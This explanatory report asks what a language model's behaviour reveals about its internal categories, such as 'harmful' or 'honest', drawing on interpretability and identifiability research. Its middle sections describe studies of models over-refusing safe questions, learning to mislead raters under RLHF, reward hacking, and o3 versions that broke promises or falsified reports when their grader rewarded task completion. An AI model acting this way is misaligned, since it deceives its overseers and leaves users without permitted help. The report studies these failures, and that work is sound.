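# What a Language Model's Behaviour Reveals About Its Internal Categories

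## Behaviour, internal categories and the labels attached to them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code or search the web for a user. People say that a model refused a request because the request was harmful, or that it gave an honest answer. These descriptions assume that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless, or honest from dishonest, as people do. But the model may sort its inputs by a different distinction that produces the same answers in most conversations, and then the ordinary word misdescribes what happens inside the model.

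### From text to activations to the next word

*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes how a language model processes text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its index number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each index to look up a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "fried". The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the text.

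Inside a layer, an operation called attention takes a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier positions, giving more weight to those that best match the current one. A small network then transforms the result. The layer adds what it computed to the list it received, so activations take in more context with each layer. For example, the embedding of "bank" is the same in "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank" as in a sentence about mortgages. In later layers, the activation at that position differs between the two sentences because attention has brought in information from "pond".

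After its last layer, the model turns the activation at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If token k has score u_k, its probability is exp(u_k) divided by the sum of exp(u_j) over all tokens j. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process to produce an essay or a refusal.

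Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta has published, has 126 layers, with 16,384 numbers per position in each layer, according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*. That makes about two million numbers, called activations, for each token of text. The activations change with every input, while the 405 billion weights, or parameters, that the model uses to compute them stay the same.

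Training sets the weights, and for present purposes it has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through billions of words and assigns a probability to each next token. The training algorithm measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then nudges the weights so that this token becomes a little more likely. In the second stage the developer adjusts the model to scores. The model produces responses, an evaluator judges them, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards responses that score well. The evaluator may be a person, an automatic test such as a check on the answer to a mathematics problem, or a reward model, which is a second model that stands in for human judges. (Jurafsky and Martin count four stages. They separate human preferences from automatic checks, and they list instruction tuning,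 in which the model learns to predict good responses to sample instructions, as a stage of its own.)

Preference data records which response evaluators preferred, but not why. In one example, a user who wants to go to the cinema asks the model to pretend to be a parent and chat with the user's daughter, who is home alone. In the preferred response, the model declines and suggests a babysitter; in the rejected one, it asks for the girl's name. Training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The evaluator may have preferred the first because impersonation is dishonest, because the child could come to harm, or because they liked its tone. In another pair, the preferred response falsely states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". It only had to be rated above the alternative, a bare "Yes" to the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie. Because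 evaluators score the text and not the computation that produces it, training leaves open which distinction the model uses to produce the text they prefer.

### Numbers without names

Researchers often call language models opaque, even though anyone with the weights can print every parameter, and every activation for any input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes this as a wealth of data that any neuroscientist would envy, but adds that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Jurafsky and Martin print an example embedding, a list of fifty numbers that begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095, and no reader could tell from the list what it stands for.

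In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a model to a compiled program. A programmer who writes y = x + 5 normally gives the variables helpful names, such as "price". Someone who has only the compiled version, which the machine runs, finds instructions and positions in memory but generally no names. To understand the program, they have to decide which stretches of memory belong together and work out what each one holds from how the instructions use it. In Olah's analogy, a model's weights correspond to the instructions and its activations to the memory. The analogy probably makes the task look a little more promising than it is. Somebody chose the names in ordinary software, so there is something to recover, but nobody chose names for the distinctions inside a language model, and some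 of them may have no name in any human language.

Olah sees this difficulty in defining a "feature", the field's usual word for a meaningful unit inside a network. Olah finds it unsatisfactory to define a feature as a property of the input that a person could put into words, such as "contains a car", because this excludes anything that humans do not understand. But a definition that includes every function of the input is too broad, since "car or cat" would then qualify as well as "car".

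An internal category is a distinction among inputs that a model computes and then uses, whether or not any human word fits it. A label is the word or phrase that a person or program attaches to that category. There is good reason to expect models to have such categories. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that if telling passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge helps to predict the next token, training will tend to make the model distinguish them. This argument supports the existence of categories but not the accuracy of their labels. A real category can keep a mistaken label until someone tries the inputs that would expose the mistake.

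Evidence about whether a label is right can be black-box or white-box. Black-box evidence is limited to what an observer can record by giving the model text and collecting what it returns. White-box evidence also uses the weights or activations, which researchers read with tools such as probes (small classifiers that predict a property from activations) and learned lists of features. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds a middle level, "grey-box" access, which includes a model's output probabilities and partial access to its internals. Here, output probabilities count as behaviour because the model returns them, and so does any reasoning it writes out before its answer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current evaluations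 by outside parties have black-box access, so independent evaluators usually have to infer a model's categories from its answers.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding draws on earlier work by Martin Davies to describe a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but it fits equally well the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules without anyone examining its internals, so behaviour is useful evidence. But Budding adds that the surviving rule would only describe what the network does. It would not identify a structure inside the network that causes the behaviour, or show an engineer what to alter to change it.

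### A model that refuses

The same ambiguity arises when assistants refuse requests. Suppose a model declines to explain how to build a bomb, readily explains how to bake bread, and does as well on thousands of similar requests. There are at least three possible explanations. The most natural is that the model has a category of harmful requests and refuses whatever falls into it. It might instead respond to alarming words such as "kill", "bomb" and "steal". Or it might track rater disapproval, refusing the kinds of requests where the people who scored its responses tended to mark down a helpful answer. In ordinary use, all three would nearly always lead to the same refusals, because dangerous requests tend to contain alarming words and raters tend to disapprove of help with them.

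Models that track harm, alarming vocabulary or raters' disapproval could respond differently to a question such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" The question comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which includes safe questions worded like unsafe ones. Many are paired with an unsafe question that differs as little as possible, such as "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) with "kill a person". *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) calls such safe questions "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". A model that tracks harm would answer the fish question. A model that tracks alarming vocabulary would refuse it, or at least show some tendency to. A model that tracks disapproval would answer if its raters read carefully, but might well refuse if they worked in haste or under instructions that rewarded caution.

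A harmful request can be politely worded. For example, a user might ask for a warm, courteous letter in a bank's name that invites elderly customers to reply with their passwords so that the bank can keep their accounts safe. The request contains no alarming word, so the vocabulary model would write the letter. The harm model would refuse. The disapproval model most likely would too, because almost any rater would recognise the fraud.

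Harm and disapproval are therefore the harder pair to separate, because they differ only where the raters were wrong. Suppose a user politely asks for a cheerful leaflet recommending that people take two common medicines together, and the combination is dangerous but only a pharmacist would know it. Raters without that training would have approved of a helpful answer, so the disapproval model writes the leaflet, while the harm model refuses if it has learned that the combination is dangerous. An experimenter can run this test only if they can recognise the raters' mistakes. Otherwise, the test questions contain the same mistakes as the scores, and the test can't distinguish the two models.

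Developers care about which of these distinctions their models use. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. It hopes they will avoid refusing a request as harmful "based on superficial features rather than careful consideration". This wording concerns how the model arrives at a refusal as well as whether it refuses, but a count of correct refusals measures only whether it refuses.

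### What it takes for a label to match

Suppose a researcher finds a category in the refusing model that is active on the bomb request and inactive on the bread request, and labels it "harmful request". The label matches if the category meets three conditions, which this report calls coverage, use and persistence.

Coverage means that the category includes the cases the label names and excludes the rest. Beckmann and Queloz discuss these two requirements as sensitivity and specificity. A category that responds to every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is sensitive to the bridge, but it might be a category for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks. To be specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, it would also have to be inactive on other bridges and landmarks. By the same standard, a category for harmful requests should be active on the bank letter and the medicine leaflet, and inactive on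 the fish.

Use means that the model relies on the category in the way the label implies. *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, a 2023 paper by Harding, makes use a condition for representation: a system represents a property only if it uses the information its activations carry about that property to perform the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying representation to a particular task, because claims about what a model represents then lose much of their generality. The tie to a task is still worth keeping for label match. A category could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly but affect only how solemn the reply sounds, while refusals depended on the request's vocabulary. Or the model could use the category to refuse requests in a chat window but not when working as an agent on somebody's files. In both cases, someone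 who expected a category labelled "harmful request" to govern refusals everywhere would be wrong, however good its coverage.

Persistence means that coverage and use still hold on inputs that weren't used to choose the label, such as requests in another language, instructions buried in a long document, or a type of fraud invented later. This condition is the hardest to establish, because no one can test every input, and it matters most to anyone relying on the label. For example, a filter that blocks requests whenever the "harmful" category is active is of little use if the category doesn't activate on new kinds of harm.

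Harding thinks that a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* omits this requirement, on the ground that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing. On either view, the possibility of error makes labels harder to judge. If the category becomes active on the fish question, it may be a harm category activating in error or a vocabulary category activating correctly. One case cannot settle which label is right, but a series of cases may, because errors that cluster around words like "gut" and "kill" favour the vocabulary label, whereas scattered errors do not. It therefore seems best to treat label match as a matter of degree, and to judge a label against rival labels that also fit the evidence so far.

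More than one of these explanations may be true. Beckmann and Queloz argue that sophisticated mechanisms in a language model coexist with crude rules of thumb. A refusal could depend on both a sense of harm and a list of bad words, in proportions that vary by request. The category behind it might also be a mixture that no one has a word for. All of these possibilities are compatible with a long record of sensible refusals. What can an observer who has only such a record establish about the categories that produced it, and what can't they establish however long the record is? What would someone who can examine the model's internals have to find before anyone should trust a label such as "harmful" or "honest"?

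## Why rewarding outputs leaves a model's categories open

Evaluators score only a model's text, so two models that reach the same responses by different routes get the same scores. The developer's intention can influence which route training produces only through those scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

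The training algorithm shifts the weights towards high-scoring responses, which strengthens whatever computation produced them, whether or not the developer intended it. So when several computations would earn the same score, which one the model learns depends on what it learned earlier and on which ones the algorithm builds most easily. Researchers call the second influence inductive bias.

A formula shows how much earlier learning can matter. Developers often reward high scores while penalising the model for drifting away from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal solution to that problem:

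π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here r(x, y) is the evaluator's score for the response y to the prompt x, π_base is the probability that the starting model gave to that response, β sets how much the score counts against the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the equation for one response, y₁, by the equation for another, y₂, gives

π_new(y₁ | x) / π_new(y₂ | x) = [π_base(y₁ | x) / π_base(y₂ | x)] · exp(β [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

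If the two responses have equal scores, the last factor is 1, and the trained model favours one over the other by exactly as much as the starting model did. Nobody has an equally neat formula for the computations that produce the responses, but when two computations lead to equal scores, something other than the score must determine which one the model uses.

### Thirty misjudged answers

Suppose a rater marks 1,000 answers as true or false, and the only mistakes are 30 false answers marked as true, each citing an impressive study that does not exist. A model earns a point each time its own verdict on an answer matches the rater's. A version of the model that tracks whether the answer is true matches the rater 970 times, while a version that tracks whether the rater will think the answer is true matches all 1,000 times.

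The two versions return identical verdicts on the 970 answers that the rater judged correctly, so any statistic computed from those verdicts is the same for both. Adding more correctly judged answers would not distinguish the two versions. A developer who checks 20 of the 1,000 answers at random has about a 54% chance of drawing none of the 30 that the rater misjudged. Drawing one helps only if, as with the medicine leaflet, the developer can recognise the rater's mistake.

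The other 30 answers do separate the versions, but on those the version that tracks the rater's opinion scores higher. Correcting the 30 ratings would remove that advantage and leave both versions with 1,000 points, so the version that tracks the truth would still not score higher.

The example works only because the rater's mistakes follow a pattern. If the rater had just pressed the wrong key occasionally, nothing in the answers would predict the mistakes, and a model would gain nothing on new answers by tracking the rater's opinion. The higher-scoring model also doesn't have to represent a rater. The rule "true, or supported by a cited study" would also earn 1,000 points, as long as the rater never caught a false answer that cited a study, so you couldn't tell from the score whether the model was using that rule or predicting what the rater would think.

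### Translating what a model knows, or simulating a human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem for a system that knows more than the people who rate it. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and rig the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor must somehow register the tampering.

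The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple scenes where people can be sure of the answer, hoping that it will also answer correctly in scenes that would fool people.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" finds the parts of the predictor's state that determine where the diamond is and translates them into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's location. A "human simulator" uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person would conclude from them. When the thief has rigged the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

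The simulator copies any mistakes made by the people who label the training scenes, so its training error is lower than the translator's, or equal if they make none. Christiano and colleagues then try to improve the training data, for example by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the scenes with what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would now fail, but one that simulated a more thorough observer, who checked for every trick a person could think of, would still pass. It would fail later, when the AI system used a trick that no human could understand.

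These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they can describe one plausible way it could fail, so their counterexamples show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would. Later proposals met similar difficulties. For example, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a human would consider.

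### The case for human categories

A good objection to this argument is that a language model probably has categories close to those of the people who wrote its pretraining text, since they distinguish true from false and harmful from harmless. Evidence that separately trained models converge gives this some support. Later training on scores would then only have to connect the model's verdict to its existing category for truth, and it would be odd for that training to build a detailed account of one rater's weaknesses instead.

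Christiano and colleagues consider a related argument from simplicity. The translator needs to specify only how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how humans reason. A training method that favours simple procedures might therefore produce the translator.

The toy case makes it possible to say what this reply requires. Suppose training maximises points minus λC, where C measures a procedure's complexity and λ sets how strongly training disfavours it. The truth-tracking version wins if

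970 − λC_true > 1,000 − λC_rater, which means λ(C_rater − C_true) > 30

Truth must be simpler for the model to use than the rater's opinion, by enough to outweigh the points the model would gain by repeating the rater's mistakes. With 100,000 answers and the same 3% error rate, repeating those mistakes would gain it 3,000 points, so collecting more data with the same flaw can make the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest several ways to reach that rate, such as penalising an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the result.

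Truth is probably not always the simpler option. Pretraining teaches a model what people believe as well as what is true, because predicting novels, exam scripts and online arguments requires predicting mistaken people too. Most of what the simulator needs may therefore already be in the model. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to represent both the grader that scores it and the user it talks to, so knowing that a category is available is not enough to tell which one the model uses. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that translation stays simple. A model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but the translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones.

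### An agent that ran past the coin

Experiments with game-playing agents show that training can favour a simple rule other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers later moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

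The scoring contained no mistakes, but it rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, and the agent learned "go right", which was apparently the easier rule to learn. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran on through it all 114 times that it got there. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so the rewards favoured neither colour nor shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

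This tie was easy to break. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to pursue coins placed anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a different learning algorithm learned to go for the coin after further, unrewarded practice on levels where the coin had been moved.

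The first two remedies depended on someone knowing which alternative to rule out and on the game scoring the new levels correctly. Neither condition is guaranteed when a person judges an answer they cannot check. However, CoinRun agents learned from scratch, without first training on human text, so their failure is weak evidence of what a pretrained language model would do.

### Learning to convince raters

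*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters make mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores that come from human judgements or imitate them. The study trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for each answer, and another to write programs. Reward models supplied the scores for the story questions. A program was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

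People then judged the outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Training raised their approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely raised correctness. With a reward model made for the task, readers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed the tests the students wrote.

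These numbers need a large correction. After examining the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models were never given the stories. The model in training received so little of each story that in about 86–88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the main way to earn reward was to be persuasive.

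Chandna and colleagues reran one of the story set-ups with the full text, a newer model and room to reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they brought back the missing-text problems but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its score rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

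The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead, though Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The rise to 72% also doesn't show that the repaired model tracks truth. A reward model that has access to the story will usually give high scores to correct answers, so a model that tracks those scores would improve as well.

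### What reward models track

Reward models make systematic mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they and similar automatic judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, they were miscalibrated against human preferences more than 50% of the time. The paper looks for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark on which many reward models scored close to chance in hard cases that controlled for style. A developer who wanted a reward model to learn a category for good answers may have partly trained one for well-formatted answers, and a language model trained on its scores is then rewarded for formatting. The language model can learn to format its answers without representing the reward model, although researchers have deliberately trained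 one model to seek high scores from reward models, as a test for auditors.

Reward models also retain earlier learning, because developers build them from language models. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, each based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The ten models showed the same general split, with those based on Llama tending to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and those based on Gemma to words about relationships.

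To test whether more training would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Offsetting the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

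This supports part of the reply from pretraining, since what a model learned earlier survives training on preferences. But the reply also requires that pretraining supply the category the developer wants and make it the easiest one to use. Gemma and Llama both learned from human text and still ended up with different leanings. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found a difference between model families. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating at coding problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended the cheating to other problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

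### Following the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model trained on scores follows what its developers want or what it has learned about its grader, the automatic process that scores it. The two usually agree, so the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages in which they conflict. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described both sides because a model that wanted to serve users might otherwise infer that users share the grader's preferences.

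Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task. The researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap also widened over the run.

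The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The late version again sided with the grader more than the early one did, but the two versions differed little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. This makes it less likely that the late version had only become more responsive to the documents in general.

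To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. But on three of four tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome an existing leaning. The documents may also change more than a model's information about its grader. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break fewer promises, possibly because they mentioned honesty so often.

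It is unclear how far these results extend to models in everyday use, which have had further training. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* includes OpenAI figures showing that reviewers confirmed written reasoning about oversight in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The commenter who cites them suspects an undercount. Written reasoning can also leave out things a model registers. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads activations, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Those signs suggest the model has a category for being graded, but not that it uses the category to decide what to do.

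## What outputs can determine in principle

An observer can record much more of a model's behaviour than its scores, including the full text of each response and sometimes the probability of every token in the vocabulary. If that record covered every possible input, how much of the model's internal workings would it determine?

### Same answers, different computations

Two programs can use different methods to decide whether a whole number is divisible by six. One checks whether the last digit is even and then whether the digits add up to a multiple of three. The other divides by six and looks for a remainder. Only the digit-checking program has a category for even numbers, but both programs give the same answer for every number, so an observer could not tell which one produced a list of answers, even an infinitely long list.

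Cognitive scientists have had terms for this since the 1980s. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, take them from Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for each input. They are strongly equivalent if they also compute it in the same way, with the same step-by-step procedure built from the same basic operations. The two divisibility programs are weakly but not strongly equivalent. (Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's strong equivalence asks too much of a comparison between brains and computers, so they rename it "hard" and use "strong" for a looser standard. Here the words keep Pylyshyn's meaning.)

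Their example from current AI is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. However, when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, it often still fits people's original choices, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean. This evidence came from outputs alone. Centaur matched people on the usual inputs but not on unusual ones, so it was never weakly equivalent to them in the full sense. If it had matched them on every input, no further test of its outputs could have revealed a difference in method.

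### What exact probabilities fix in the last layer

The divisibility programs are hard to tell apart partly because they output only yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, and those probabilities carry more information about how the model computed them than a yes or no does.

In its last step, a model has an activation for the text so far, which can be written as a vector (a list of numbers) f(x), where x is the text. It also has a vector g(y) of the same length for each token y in its vocabulary. The token's score is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply the matching entries and add the results. After softmax, the token's probability is

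p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that f = (1, 2) for some text and g = (3, 1) for some token. The score is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Another model might have f′ = (3, 2) and g′ = (3, −2), which gives 3×3 + 2×(−2) = 5 as well.

The match extends beyond this one pair. The primed vectors come from the originals by the rule f′ = (f₁ + f₂, f₂) and g′ = (g₁, g₂ − g₁), and for any numbers at all

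(f₁ + f₂)g₁ + f₂(g₂ − g₁) = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂

If someone applied the rule to every text and every token, the altered model would therefore give exactly the same probabilities as the original. If a researcher had labelled the first entry of f "harm" in the original, that entry would hold a different quantity in the altered model, and the researcher could not detect the change from the outputs.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that, under one condition, the vectors of two models with identical outputs can differ only in this way. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem. Suppose two models have vectors of the same length, d, and give exactly the same probability to every token after every text. Then a single invertible matrix M (a linear rule that can be undone, like the one above) turns one model's text vectors into the other's, so that f(x) = M f′(x)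 for every text x. A matching rule connects their token vectors, once we subtract the vector of some reference token from each.

The condition, called diversity, requires the text vectors in at least one of the models to point in enough different directions to fill all d dimensions, and the differences between that model's token vectors to do the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that the condition is easy to meet because models usually have many more tokens than dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens.

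The proof is short. Compare the log-probabilities of a token y and a reference token y₀, and Z(x) cancels:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)]

The left side depends only on outputs, so it is the same for both models. Any d tokens with linearly independent difference vectors give d linear equations for the d entries of f(x), and the other model's equations for those tokens have the same left sides. Solving them expresses f(x) as a matrix times f′(x). The matrix depends on the chosen tokens but not on the text, so the same matrix works for every text.

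A linear rule of this kind can stretch and skew a space, but it never merges two points, and it keeps flat boundaries flat. So if a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless requests in one model's last layer, another flat boundary separates the same requests in the last layer of any model with the same outputs. In the example above, the test f₁ > 0 becomes f′₁ − f′₂ > 0. Black-box evidence can therefore determine whether such a boundary exists. But it can't establish that two requests are close together in the last layer, at least in the ordinary sense of distance, because the rule can change distances and angles.

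Marconato and colleagues removed the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have vectors of different lengths. They proved that two models give the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear rules connect the parts of their vectors that contribute to the dot products. The other parts can differ in any way. For example, if the original model had f = (1, 2, 7) and every token vector had a zero in third place, the 7 could be 700 without affecting any score. Since the last activation feeds only into the token scores, the model doesn't use the leftover part, so nothing there counts as an internal category.

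Some facts about the last layer can even be read off the probabilities. Researchers have often noticed that the step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such steps are parallel, within the part of the space that affects the scores, exactly when

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β · log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

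for every text x, with the same non-zero number β. An observer with the full probabilities could look for this pattern without access to the weights. But the theorem doesn't supply the name "superlative". As Marconato and colleagues note, the same relation could hold among four meaningless strings of characters. Outputs can fix a pattern in the last layer and still leave a person to decide what to call it.

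The theorems also require exact equality for every text and token, and models that share a vocabulary. Two separately trained models almost never meet that standard. Perfect training on the same data would produce exact equality only if both models could represent the distribution of real text exactly, and Marconato and colleagues doubt that they can. Softmax gives every token some probability, but many strings of tokens never occur in human writing.

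### The layers before the last

The model uses its last layer to choose the next token. But a category such as "harmful request" presumably has much of its effect in earlier layers, where these theorems do not apply.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains why outputs reveal much less about earlier layers, using the example of a small network with 32 neurons in one layer. Suppose that layer gains two neurons that receive identical inputs, and one adds a vector to the result while the other subtracts the same vector. The two always cancel, so every output is unchanged even though the layer now has 34 neurons. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites a wider body of work on how different weights can produce the same function.

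A cancelling pair has no effect on the output, so it isn't a category. The harder cases resemble the divisibility programs, where both computations affect the output. One network might sort requests into kinds of harm before producing a refusal, while another detects hundreds of separate topics and never groups them as harmful. If both networks pass the same activations to the last layer, their outputs will match on every input.

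In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues described the question of when outputs determine intermediate layers as an open problem. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) offers what it calls the first general-purpose result for intermediate layers. The result requires the part of the network after the layer in question to roughly preserve distances, so that activations that differ clearly at that layer still differ clearly at the last one, and similar activations stay similar. Where this holds, the last layer constrains the earlier one. The condition probably fails in some of the cases that matter here, because a model that gives the same refusal to many kinds of dangerous request may discard most of the differences between those requests before the last layer.

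### Nearly the same outputs

Since real models never match exactly, it would be convenient if small differences in output meant small differences inside. Researchers usually measure the difference between two models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For models that assign probabilities p and q after the same text, it is

KL = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)]

added up over all tokens y and then averaged over texts. It is zero only if the two models agree completely.

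Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear rule connects their last-layer text vectors. In their construction, each text vector lies near the vector of its most likely token, so the texts form clusters. To make the second model, they move the clusters around, together with their token vectors. Each text keeps the same angle to its most likely token but has different neighbours. They then lengthen the token vectors in both models, which pushes the probability of the most likely token towards one. The KL divergence was 0.8866 at length 3 and 0.0001 at length 18, but the similarity of the text vectors never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means a perfect linear relation.

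Two models can have a small KL divergence even when they give very different probability ratios for a pair of unlikely tokens. Suppose that after some text one model gives "ship" a probability of 0.0009 and "horse" 0.0001, a second model swaps these two probabilities, and the models agree on everything else. The two tokens contribute 0.0009 × log 9 − 0.0001 × log 9, or about 0.0018, to the KL divergence. If both tokens were a thousand times less likely, they would contribute about 0.0000018, but the ratio of "ship" to "horse" would still be nine to one in one model and one to nine in the other. The proof above recovers the text vectors from the logarithms of such ratios.

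Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in trained networks. They repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with only two numbers per image in the last layer. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same error on test images (1.18 and 1.19), but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The result therefore shows that equally good networks can differ inside, which is a weaker claim than the theorem. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the differences the theorem allows may be rare in large models.

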